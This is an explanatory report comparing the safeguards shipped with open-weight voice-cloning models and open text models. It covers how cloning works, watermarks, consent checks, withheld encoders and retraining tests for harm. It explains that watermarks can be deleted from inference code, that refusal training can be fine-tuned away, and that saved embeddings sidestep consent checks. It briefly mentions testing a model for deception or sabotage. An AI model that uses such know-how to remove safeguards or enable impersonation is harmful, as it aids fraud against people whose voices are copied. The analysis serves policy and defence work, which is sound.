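# Why open-weight speech synthesis models ship with weaker safeguards than text models

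## How does a model copy a voice, and what does publishing its weights hand over?

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. Phone assistants, audiobook publishers and screen readers use it, and so do people who have lost their speech to illness or accident. Many TTS models can also clone a voice, producing speech that sounds like a particular person. Current models need only a few seconds of recorded speech from that person (the reference clip) and no further training. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning.

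Many voice-cloning models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the weights (the millions or billions of numbers set in training) and anyone can download, run and alter them. Open text models usually come with a usage policy and refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests, but open cloning models often come with little more than a licence and a short warning. This difference stems in part from how cloning works and what a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

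### From a clip and a sentence to a waveform

Voxtral TTS, which the French company Mistral released in March 2026, is a convenient example because its developers documented each stage. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) lists three components: a language-model backbone of 3.4 billion parameters, an acoustic model of 390 million and an audio codec of 300 million. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet et al., 2026) describes how they fit together. Suppose someone has ten seconds of a person's speech and wants that voice to say "Paris is a beautiful city!"

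The first half of the codec, the audio encoder, cuts the clip into 80-millisecond frames and reduces each frame to 37 whole numbers, or tokens. One token comes from a vocabulary of 8,192 and mostly tracks the words, because the developers trained it to match the internal states of a speech recogniser. Each of the other 36 takes one of 21 levels and carries acoustic detail. At 12.5 frames per second, that makes 12.5 × (log₂ 8192 + 36 × log₂ 21), or about 2,140 bits per second, so the ten-second clip fits into less than 3 kilobytes.

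The backbone started as Ministral 3B, one of Mistral's small text models. Its input is the 125 frames of the clip followed by the tokens of the sentence. Much like a text model, it then predicts the next token, which here is the word-tracking token for the first 80 milliseconds of new speech. The acoustic model supplies the other 36 tokens. It starts from random noise and moves the values in eight steps towards ones that fit the backbone's current state, a technique called flow matching. The finished frame goes back into the backbone, and the loop repeats until the backbone predicts an end-of-audio token. Two seconds of speech take 25 rounds. The decoder, which is the second half of the codec, then turns the frames into a waveform.

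The model learns to imitate voices from its training examples. Each example joins a voice reference to the transcript and audio of another stretch of speech. Training scores the model only on the second stretch, so the model does better when it reproduces the reference voice. Liu and colleagues then generated several versions of many sentences, chose better and worse ones by criteria that included intelligibility and similarity to the speaker, and trained the model to favour the better ones. Developers of text models can use the same method, direct preference optimisation, to teach refusals.

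Other models use an encoder to compress the clip into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that represents the voice, instead of keeping the clip as context. In Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini*, an open model with 0.9 billion parameters, one line of the sample code makes this embedding from a 5- to 10-second clip. Both designs take in a new voice through the encoder, which Mistral left out of the Voxtral download.

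None of this takes special hardware. At two bytes per parameter, Voxtral's weights come to about 8 gigabytes, and Mistral's download page, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, lists a single graphics processor with at least 16 gigabytes of memory as the requirement, which consumer cards can meet. The quality is not clearly below that of paid services either. In blind comparisons of cloned voices, native speakers preferred Voxtral to Flash v2.5, a model from the large hosted provider ElevenLabs, 68.4% of the time. Mistral ran that test itself, with two well-known voices per language, and the result ranged from 87.8% in Spanish to an even split in Dutch. ElevenLabs has since released newer models. The test is decent evidence that an open-weight model had caught up with a commercial product, but weaker evidence that it was better than commercial products in general.

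### How much speech a clone needs

Researchers usually score a voice clone by running the generated audio and a real recording through a speaker-verification network, which turns each into an embedding, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two. A score of 1 means the embeddings point the same way. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, used this measure on a model that generates video with sound. Similarity rose as the reference clip lengthened from about one second to four, then levelled off. On one of their measures, it dropped sharply for clips under two seconds, where they suspect the encoder is the bottleneck. The plateau may be partly due to their training, which used reference clips of 1.2 to 4 seconds.

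Four seconds is not a general limit. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSE-TTS*, tested 30 speakers and found similarity still climbing at the longest clip they tried: 0.378 at 3 seconds, 0.448 at 6, 0.518 at 12 and 0.569 at 24. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, measured 0.56 at 5 seconds and 0.64 to 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds with a Turkish model, whose speech became unintelligible when the clip ran to a minute or more. (The teams used different verification networks, so their scores are comparable only within each study.)

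Ratings by human listeners level off sooner. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), the average similarity rating rose from 3.87 out of 5 with a 2-second clip to 4.02 with 6 seconds, and barely changed with 8. An early system, *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018), peaked at 3.31 with 3 seconds. Its developers attributed this to an embedding too small to hold the extra information in a longer clip. The useful length therefore depends on the design, and newer designs can use more. Needing a longer clip hardly protects the speaker, because a voicemail greeting supplies five seconds and a posted video supplies thirty.

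A cosine score also doesn't directly measure what a person hears. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. Listeners answered "same" 69% of the time for two different real recordings of one person, 59% for a real recording and a clone of that person made by a commercial system, and 26% for real recordings of two different people. However, in 78% of the trials the listener had not correctly named the first speaker, so the study is weak evidence of how a parent would judge a child's voice over the phone.

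### Fine-tuned voices and fixed voices

A closer copy requires fine-tuning, which means training the model further on one speaker's recordings to change its weights. Saygili and colleagues fine-tuned a model with one to five minutes of speech per voice. Training a small add-on to the weights took about two minutes on one data-centre processor, and average similarity for four speakers rose from about 0.65 to 0.77. Anyone with the weights, the recordings, a suitable processor and some skill can do this, but customers of a hosted service can fine-tune only if the provider offers it.

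Models at the other end have only fixed voices. hexgrad's *Kokoro-82M* (2024), a popular small open model, came with a few voices as ready-made files and no encoder. Its developer attributed the lack of cloning to the training set, which held less than 100 hours of audio. Saygili and colleagues published an even smaller model, with 7.6 million parameters and one synthetic voice. It made fewer character errors than any of the 14 other systems they ran on a Turkish reading test, but sounded less natural than their larger model, which can clone. They concluded that the extra parameters contribute more to flexibility than to clear speech. A developer can therefore publish a useful speech model that does not clone voices. A swindler could still use such a model to read out a script, but not to copy the voice of a victim's relative.

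### What a provider controls and a publisher gives up

A hosted service runs the model on the provider's own computers, so every voice clip, text and output passes through them. The measures described in ElevenLabs' *Safety* all depend on the provider running the model. The company vets customers at sign-up, blocks the cloning of celebrity and other high-risk voices, monitors use with classifiers and human reviewers, bans violators and refers crimes to the police.

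In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The detection firm Pindrop concluded that ElevenLabs' technology had almost certainly produced the audio. ElevenLabs' own detector gave the phone recording a 2% chance of being synthetic or the company's work, and 84% only after Pindrop had cleaned the audio. ElevenLabs still traced the user and suspended the account, though only after the calls had gone out, as Murphy, Metz and Bergen reported in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account* (2024), citing a person familiar with the matter. The service also required a credit card for voice cloning.

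Hosting a model lets a company control how it is used, but doesn't guarantee that control. Saygili and colleagues work for a company that keeps its cloning model on its own servers, and they acknowledge that when a user clones a voice from a short clip, "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse".

Once people have downloaded the weights, the provider can no longer control how they use the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for open models in general, users can switch off any safeguard outside the model and fine-tune away those inside it, the weights spread irreversibly, and nobody can monitor their use centrally. For a cloning model, the comparison is roughly as follows.

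| What the provider can do | Hosted service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| See | The account, the clip, the text and the audio | Nothing after the download |
| Block | A customer, a voice or a text | Only what the publisher built in, until a user removes it |
| Log | Every request | The number of downloads |
| Withdraw | The model, for everyone at once | The download page, but not the copies |

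The largest difference may be that a company can withdraw a hosted model but not one whose weights it has published. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update had made OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month and which nobody can roll back. Mistral's newest speech model, Voxtral 3, is available only on the company's servers, as Bartlett reported in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* (2026). Mistral therefore keeps control of Voxtral 3, but not of its open-weight March model, which at one point was drawing about 87,000 downloads a month.

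The lack of oversight is also a large part of why people want open weights. A clinic can keep its patients' recordings on its own machines, and researchers can study a model's internals without asking permission.

### Five places for a safeguard

A developer who decides to publish can still put protection in the training data, the weights, the inference code, the hosting site or the licence. These differ mostly in who can undo the protection afterwards.

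Nobody can change the data a published model was trained on, although anyone can train the model further on new recordings. Filtering the original data looks like a promising safeguard for text models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered hazardous material out of a model's training text, and the resulting gap in knowledge lasted through 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining, more than ten times what the best defences added after the main training could withstand. Casper and colleagues caution that filtering seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge but much less well for simpler tendencies, such as whether a model refuses a request. It is an open question whether the ability to clone a voice is more like technical knowledge or one of these simpler tendencies.

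Safeguards in the weights include refusal training and watermarks that the model has learned to produce itself. A developer can also leave a component out. Anyone who has the weights can alter them by fine-tuning, which takes some data, computing time and skill. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they expect that defences can at best make harmful retraining burdensome. Retraining can also add abilities. Mikheev and colleagues added voice cloning to a model that lacked it, using one extra layer and a fairly short round of fine-tuning.

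A developer can most easily add an audio watermark, a text filter or a check that the speaker has agreed in the inference code, the program that runs the model. Safeguards are also easiest to remove there, because whoever runs the program can edit it and delete a step without any training or data.

A hosting site such as Hugging Face can require people to log in and accept terms before they download a model, and it can take the model down. Users cannot change those rules, but the rules have no effect once someone has downloaded the files. Voxtral's page there links to 4 fine-tuned and 12 compressed versions, which would remain if the original were removed.

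A licence is the one safeguard that users cannot edit, because only the rights holder can offer different terms. But users can ignore it, and licences for speech models often have little to do with safety. Voxtral's licence forbids commercial use because, as Mistral explains, the recordings behind the preset voices came with that condition. The download page addresses misuse with one sentence that makes users responsible for obeying the law and a separate ban on infringing other people's rights. Terms like these can influence a company that has lawyers and a reputation, but not someone planning a fraud, who is already prepared to break a more serious rule.

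## What safeguards do open speech models ship with?

Safeguards vary widely among open speech models. Some have only a licence, some mark the audio they generate, and some can't copy a new voice at all. The table below compares ten models. All are from 2025 and 2026 except Kokoro, which is slightly older.

Because the sample is hand-picked, it can show what developers do but not how often they do it. It includes well-known model families, research models from the past year and examples of different kinds of protection. A simple count would also mislead, because some models have far more users than others. Zyphra's page for ZONOS2 showed 587 downloads in a month, a tiny fraction of Voxtral's.

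The table describes the downloadable models, which can differ from the same company's hosted service. Voxtral, for example, can clone a new voice on Mistral's servers, but the downloaded version cannot. "None described" means that the developer's documentation discussed in this section mentions no such safeguard, and a dash means that the sources named here do not settle the question.

| Model (developer, date) | Size | Licence | Clones from a clip | Watermark by default | Consent check | Cloning component held back | What the developer tells users about misuse |
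|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZONOS2 (Zyphra, June 2026) | 8B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | None described | None described | No | Nothing on the download page or in the launch post |
| ZONOS3-Mini (Zyphra, November 2026) | 0.9B | — | Yes | None described | None described | No | Nothing in the technical report |
| T5Gemma-TTS (Third Intelligence and University of Tokyo, April 2026) | 4B | Google's Gemma terms and dataset licences apply | Yes | None described | None described | No | Advice to add safeguards before building products |
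| Qwen3-TTS (Alibaba, January 2026) | 0.6B and 1.7B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | — | — | No | — |
| Chatterbox (Resemble AI, 2025) | 0.5B | MIT | Yes | Yes | None described | No | A one-line warning |
| Chatterbox-Turbo (Resemble AI, 2025) | 0.35B | MIT | Yes | Yes | None described | No | The same warning |
| Chatterbox Multilingual v3 (Resemble AI, June 2026) | 0.5B | MIT | Yes | Yes, but not in the NVIDIA version | None described | No | — |
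| BanglaBox (research team, October 2026) | 0.5B (main component) | MIT | Yes | Yes, according to its developers | Only for speakers in the training data | No | A statement of risks and safeguards |
| Kokoro (hexgrad, 2024) | 0.08B | Apache 2.0 | No | — | Not applicable | No, it never had one | — |
| Voxtral TTS (Mistral, March 2026) | 4B | Non-commercial | No | — | — | Yes, the audio encoder | Users must obey the law and respect others' rights |

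### A licence and little else

Zyphra released ZONOS2 with no visible safeguards. *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters, of which about 900 million are active at any step. Zyphra trained it on more than 6 million hours of speech, including podcasts, audiobooks and web recordings. Zyphra published the weights and inference code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software.

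The download page for Zyphra's *ZONOS2* explains how to clone a voice but doesn't mention a watermark, the speaker's permission or misuse. With a few commands, the user copies the code, installs it and starts a server on their own computer, naming a folder of recordings of the voices to clone. The program searches the folder for eight common audio formats, including WAV and MP3, and automatically selects the newest voice. The user then types a sentence into a web page or sends it with a one-line command.

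This setup needs Linux and an NVIDIA graphics processor, but another version runs on an ordinary processor. According to its download page, *ZONOS2 — GGUF*, that version covers the whole process, including the speaker encoder, so it has everything a user needs for cloning.

The server also accepts a saved embedding in place of a recording. To make an embedding, the encoder reduces a clip to 2,048 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at four bytes each. Anyone who is sent this small file can clone the speaker without ever having a recording, so a consent check that compares recordings would have no clip to examine.

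Zyphra's documentation doesn't mention a watermark, though the code could still add one. A bank or a journalist wouldn't know how to look for an undocumented watermark, so it would do little for anyone outside the company.

Zyphra also used recognisable voices to advertise the model. Its launch post, *ZONOS2*, includes samples labelled "Trump", "Obama" and "David Attenborough", with no indication of whether any of these people agreed. The scripts are jokes in which the Trump clone defends an anime character and the Obama clone calls for American workers to build a giant robot. The samples suggest that Zyphra saw the ability to copy a famous person's voice without a permission step as a selling point, although parody of public figures is a legitimate use of cloning and listeners are unlikely to mistake these clips for real speeches.

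The post also includes versions of each voice by competing systems. It has ElevenLabs samples for five of the seven voices, but not for Trump or Obama. Zyphra doesn't explain the gap, but it would fit ElevenLabs' policy of blocking clones of high-risk voices. If so, the policy is selective, because the post does include an ElevenLabs version of Attenborough. The post also has samples of both presidents from Cartesia, another hosted provider, so hosting doesn't guarantee such a block.

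Five months later, Zyphra released a model that needs much less hardware. In *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) report that it clones voices in real time inside a web browser, on a Pixel 9 phone or a MacBook Air. The smallest version takes up 0.66 gigabytes. On their similarity measure, its clones scored 81.2 out of 100, higher than the 73.8 for different real recordings of the same speaker. That comparison is biased in the model's favor, because Zyphra used the same scoring network to choose and reward outputs during training. The company also published the training code, so others can adapt the model more easily. The report covers the design, data and tests in detail but has no section on misuse.

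Large companies also publish speech models. The Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu and a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University jointly developed dots.tts and released its weights and code (*dots.tts Technical Report*, 2026). Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS under Apache 2.0 in January 2026 and advertises that it can clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

Cloning a voice with Qwen3-TTS takes little skill, as a test by the software developer Willison shows. In *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, he describes using a free demonstration page on Hugging Face. He recorded himself reading his own biography, pasted in the transcript, typed the text he wanted to hear and pressed "Clone & Generate". The form in his screenshot had two other settings, language and model size. He concluded that anyone with a graphics processor or a browser that can reach Hugging Face can clone a voice.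 His post is about quality and ease of use, so it is not evidence on whether Qwen3-TTS marks its output.

### A watermark in the inference code

Resemble AI, which sold synthetic voices until August 2026, describes three Chatterbox models with 350 to 500 million parameters on its download page, *Chatterbox TTS*. Using one takes a few lines of code to load the model, give it a sentence and the location of a reference clip, and save the result.

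As the last step of generation, the program automatically adds an inaudible watermark called PerTh. A second short script checks a recording and returns 1 if it finds the watermark and 0 if it does not. The detection software is free, so a platform or a journalist can check recordings without Resemble AI's help.

The download page claims nearly 100% detection even after compression, editing and "common manipulations". *Chatterbox Multilingual v3* (Jin, 2026), Resemble AI's announcement of a later model, gives that figure only for unmodified audio and says detection "degrades gracefully" after changes. It adds that the company has not published systematic tests against people who deliberately try to remove the watermark.

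A positive result is also of limited use to an investigator, because the watermark identifies Chatterbox but not the version of the model or the person who used it. If the person behind the fake Biden calls had used a downloaded copy of Chatterbox, the watermark could at most have confirmed that the voice was synthetic, and investigators would have had no account to trace.

Resemble AI's arrangement with NVIDIA shows that the watermark is separate from the weights. NVIDIA distributes Chatterbox Multilingual v3 as a package for companies that need to serve many users at once. The package uses the same weights as the free download, but only the free download watermarks its output by default. Companies using the package, which are likely to generate a lot of speech, have to ask Resemble AI for a key if they want the watermark.

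A simple edit to *Chatterbox*'s inference code can remove the watermark step, and according to the download page, people who install the program from source can modify it. Resemble AI writes on the product page that removing the mark is "explicitly against the intended use", but the MIT licence allows people to change the software and does not require them to keep the watermark.

A default like this can still be useful. Jin argues that listeners can no longer reliably recognise synthetic speech in most languages, and that marking it has so little downside that there is no reason to leave the mark off. Many people never change a default, so a prankster who follows the instructions will produce marked audio, but a fraudster can learn from the same instructions what to delete to avoid the mark.

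Resemble AI tells users to supply a clip of a voice they "have permission to use", but nothing in the documentation suggests that the software checks for permission. The same page advertises cloning with samples labelled "Rick", "Stewie" and "Conan". The warning on the download page reads "Don't use this model to do bad things", followed by a note that the prompts come from freely available internet data. If that includes the voice clips, it doesn't mean the speakers agreed, since almost any public figure's voice is freely available online.

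Resemble AI requires people to share their contact information before downloading the weights of another model, Chatterbox Nano. This creates a record of who downloaded them and may deter people who don't want to identify themselves.

In August 2026, Resemble AI stopped selling speech synthesis and moved to detecting deepfakes. The Chatterbox code remains public as an archive, with no support or updates. Two months earlier, Jin had listed improvements in progress, including marks that identify the customer and tests of whether marks survive deliberate removal. These improvements are now unlikely to reach the public version unless someone else continues the work.

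### Advice for the next developer

Some research teams recommend safeguards to later users but report none of their own. One example is T5Gemma-TTS, a speech model with 4 billion parameters that Arata and Kurihara built from one of Google's text models (*T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report*, 2026). They trained it on about 170,000 hours of English, Chinese and Japanese speech. Its weights are public, and it needs roughly three seconds of audio to clone a voice.

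In their report, the model's developers warn that people could use it for impersonation, fraud and disinformation. They urge practitioners to consider watermarks, speaker consent checks and limits on deployment before building voice cloning into products, but describe no such measure in their own release. They also leave users to comply with the licences of the material behind the model, including a speech dataset licensed only for non-commercial academic research.

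This advice might influence a company that is designing a product and has a legal department. But someone who downloads the model to imitate a relative's voice never builds a product, so they never reach the stage at which Arata and Kurihara want safeguards added.

Their position has some merit. Researchers can't foresee every use, anyone could delete a watermark from their code, and a consent check might get in the way of the scientific work for which they published the model. But these points count less against a watermark than against a consent check, because a watermark leaves the research possible and Resemble AI had already shipped one by default. A safeguard is likely to achieve less if later users can remove it, but that is a weak reason to leave it out.

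VoxMel, a model from several Chinese universities and Kyoto University, comes with similar advice. In *VoxMel TTS Technical Report*, Guan, Ye and colleagues (2026) write that any release should document the consent behind its training data, define acceptable uses and consider watermarks and tested detectors. They link to a code repository and a Hugging Face account but describe no watermark or consent check for VoxMel itself. Both teams describe the risk and name measures that might reduce it, so neither can have left safeguards out because it overlooked the risk.

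*BanglaBox* (Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small team can include a watermark with very little work. The team fine-tuned Chatterbox to speak Bangladeshi Bangla, using 520 hours of recordings from 36 speakers. The resulting model can clone a voice from a clip of 3 to 10 seconds. The team says it offers three concrete safeguards "rather than a policy disclaimer", but the three differ greatly in what they protect.

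The most useful safeguard is the watermark. To build BanglaBox, Ahmed and colleagues retrained only the component that converts text into speech tokens, and left the voice encoder and waveform generator unchanged. The PerTh watermark is added in a separate step at the end, so they could keep it without any new training, and they report that it marks every output. A default in one model can therefore spread to models built from it. Chatterbox-Turbo's page lists 7 fine-tuned and 13 compressed versions, and the developers of each could have kept the watermark or dropped it. Anyone who adapts BanglaBox has the same choice, since its code is also under the MIT licence.

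The second safeguard is consent from the speakers in the training data. The 13 people who recorded in the team's studio, supplying 367 of the 520 hours, signed consent forms beforehand. This ensured that their voices weren't used without permission, but it doesn't protect a stranger whose clip a user feeds into the finished model. A developer can truthfully say that a model was trained on voices used with consent, even though it will copy anyone's voice.

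The third safeguard is a restriction to research use, which conflicts with the licences. The speakers' consent forms exclude commercial use of the recordings. But Ahmed and colleagues published the recordings under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0) and the weights under the MIT licence, both of which permit commercial use, and they describe the release as unconditional. Of the three safeguards, only the watermark changes the model's output.

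### Models that cannot clone as published

A model with fixed voices needs no consent check, but its users give up voice cloning. Arata and Kurihara tested one such model, Kokoro, which ignores the reference clip. As expected, its English output scored low for similarity to the reference speaker, at 0.10, against 0.52 to 0.71 for the four cloning models. Its speech was otherwise good, with the highest estimated naturalness (4.51 out of 5) and the second-lowest word error rate (8%), both measured by an automatic system. Kokoro did much worse in German and Korean, for which it had no suitable voice or pronunciation software.

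A fixed set of voices seems a small loss for anyone who needs a screen reader or an audiobook in English, but people who want to keep their own voice after an illness would lose the feature they care about most. Kokoro's protection is a side effect of its small training set, so a developer with more data would have to choose fixed voices deliberately.

Other developers have built models that can clone voices but left out of the download the component that takes in a new voice. Mistral withheld Voxtral's encoder, and ByteDance's MegaTTS3 and the TTS model from the French laboratory Kyutai also came without this component. Users get voices that the developer has prepared, but not the means of making new ones. They can't undo this by deleting a line of code, as they can with Chatterbox's watermark, because the download never included the component.

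However, developers can build on an encoder that another company has published. Clark and colleagues took the speaker encoder for ZONOS2 from Qwen3-TTS and trained their own model to use its embeddings. This took a large training run, and it doesn't show that the same encoder would work with Voxtral. But it means that one company's decision to withhold an encoder has a limited effect on the overall supply of cloning models.

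Developers can also withdraw a model's code after release, as Microsoft did with VibeVoice in 2025, soon after releasing it. In November 2026, Clark and colleagues still included the 7-billion-parameter version among the systems they tested against ZONOS3-Mini, and ran it on speech in 35 languages.

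## Are open text models better protected?

Open text models generally come with more protection than open speech models, though how much depends on the developer. A few companies train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its training data and test it for misuse before they publish it. Others release the weights with a standard software licence and little information about safety. Someone who has the weights can also remove refusal training, the protection people most associate with text models.

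### What comes with an open text model

Besides filtering the training data and training the model to refuse, some developers publish a classifier, a separate model that checks each request before it reaches the main model and each answer before it reaches the user. A usage policy lists what people may not do with the model. Before release, a developer can test whether the model would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network.

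Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten text models, some of which also accept images, for safeguards suited to open weights. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025 and chose each one's most downloaded model from that year. Six of the ten developers mention selecting training data for safety. Alibaba and Google devote one to three sentences to it for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, while IBM devotes a section to it for Granite 3.3. Some of the six describe safety training at a later stage rather than filtering of the main training data. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, two leading Chinese models, don't mention selecting data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after being retrained for harm. None of the ten developers reported training a model to resist such retraining, releasing it in stages or adding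 a way to trace it.

Developers may use safeguards they don't report, and the survey left out ordinary refusal training and classifiers, such as those Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA publish to go with their text models. The survey also covered six image and video models, chosen mainly because people use such models to make deepfakes, and only two of their developers mention selecting data for safety. Weak safeguards therefore seem to be common among open models that generate media, not just speech models.

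### OpenAI's test of a model retrained for harm

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove hazardous material from the training data, especially on biological weapons, and then trained the models to refuse a wide range of requests.

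The refusals worked well on simple tests. On OpenAI's standard set of harmful requests, gpt-oss-120b gave an acceptable answer at least 96.7% of the time in every category. It did nearly as well when testers added known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. On a harder set that resembled real conversations, its scores ranged from 97% for sexual content involving minors to 69% for non-violent wrongdoing, the category where help with a scam would most naturally fall. OpenAI's hosted model o4-mini scored about the same or somewhat lower in most categories of the harder set. So as long as nobody changed it, the open model was about as well protected as a hosted one.

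In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that testing an open model's refusals covers only the version the developer releases, while a determined attacker would use a modified one. They therefore modified gpt-oss-120b themselves before OpenAI decided whether to publish it.

They imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a model like gpt-oss but couldn't build one from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, the two areas where they thought retraining might make it dangerous.

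OpenAI's threshold for concern in biology, which it calls "High" capability, is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below that level. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1. It did worse than o3 in hacking.

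Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not advance them much. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. Three sets of outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the test, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

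When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models, they retrained only gpt-oss for harm, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the others and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss would add. The standard itself is a bigger weakness, because if each developer may publish a model that is only slightly more dangerous than those already available, many small increases can add up to a large one. The test also didn't cover fraud or impersonation, and its results apply to the models of mid-2025.

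### Google, Thinking Machines and Z.ai

Google offers classifiers called ShieldGemma alongside its Gemma models. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, the classifier is very sensitive to how its user words the safety rules and may misjudge ambiguous or subtle language. For ShieldGemma 2, which checks images, Google filtered child sexual abuse material out of the training data and tested the model on about 500 examples for each rule. A ready-made classifier can save a lot of work for a company building an app on Gemma, but someone who wants harmful output can run Gemma without it.

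Thinking Machines, an American company, took an approach closer to OpenAI's. In July 2026 it released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that accepts text, images and audio. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests in 17 languages, using harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them. Before release, four outside organisations each tested a different area: general misuse, conversations with vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and attempts by the model to deceive or sabotage. The company also retrained Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found that the retrained model gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models could.

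Thinking Machines published these conclusions without the underlying scores, so outsiders cannot easily check them. Willison, in *Inkling* (2026), noted that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers, and that the accompanying training data document contained almost nothing of interest. A company can evidently test a model at length but document it briefly, so a short model card is only weak evidence that a developer skipped the tests.

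The most notable change in 2026 came from Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-4.5. On 14 August, it announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting them that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. The company also trained or configured the model to reject malicious requests while still helping with legitimate security tests, and published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects.

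Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the safety organisation Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary protection with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Two weeks gives defenders some time to fix flaws, but once the weights are public, anyone can use the model without vetting.

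Z.ai has since helped turn this approach into general advice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from Concordia AI and Z.ai, recommends testing an open model after modifying it as a well-resourced attacker might. It would allow full release only if the risk remained acceptable even for versions without safeguards. For riskier models, it suggests staged or restricted access, and for the most dangerous ones, no release until the developer has re-evaluated them. The framework applies only to general-purpose models near the frontier of capability, so it wouldn't cover a typical voice-cloning model, even though it warns that open weights make it easier to produce unmarked synthetic audio.

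### What 500 model cards contain

Four well-documented companies can't show what is typical. The broadest evidence comes from *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which audited the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. The audit searched the models' cards, the documentation pages that developers publish with them, for safety-related words in 12 categories based on a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. It also recorded each model's licence and whether it had a usage policy.

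| What the audit looked for | Models | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-related content in the card | 376 | 75.2% |
| A usage policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The 75.2% almost certainly overstates how many cards contain useful discussion of safety. The search words include "ecosystem", "availability" and "synthetic", which often appear in descriptions unrelated to risk. Merely praising a model's "capabilities" would make a card count towards both information security and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, the two most common categories. It is more telling that 124 of the 500 models had no safety-related content even by this generous measure. Chae and colleagues also found that in many safety sections, developers only warn that a model may produce harmful content, without explaining what they tested or when the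 safeguards fail.

A word search can also miss safety information in a separate technical report. The audit is therefore good evidence of what people see when they download a model, but weaker evidence of what its developer did before releasing it.

The number of safety-related words in model cards varied widely between companies. Cards from Meta and Google used many more than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Developers apparently follow their own house style, regardless of how widely a model is used.

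Usage policies vary in a similar way. Meta builds its policy into the licence for its Llama models and can end the licence of anyone who breaks it. DeepSeek attaches restrictions to its main models, but it releases the smaller models distilled from them under the MIT licence and the terms of the base model used for each. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but the model cards and licences don't refer to it, so the audit didn't count it. Counting it for every Qwen model would raise the share of models with a policy from 21% to about 40%, but the policy is unlikely to have much effect if nobody sees it when downloading a model.

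Even a visible policy can conflict with the licence. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the models had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT, which they argue leave little legal room for a separate document to forbid particular uses. The Gemma models in the audit had Google's own terms, which listed prohibited uses, but Google's *Gemma 4 31B* page gives the newer model's licence as Apache, which has no such list. Software companies like familiar licences because their lawyers already understand them, but the switch makes it harder for Google to forbid misuse.

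### How long the protections last

People who hold the weights can undo refusal training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. For this reason, Thinking Machines concluded that nobody should treat refusals as a durable safeguard for an open model. But many users lack the skill or motive to remove them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

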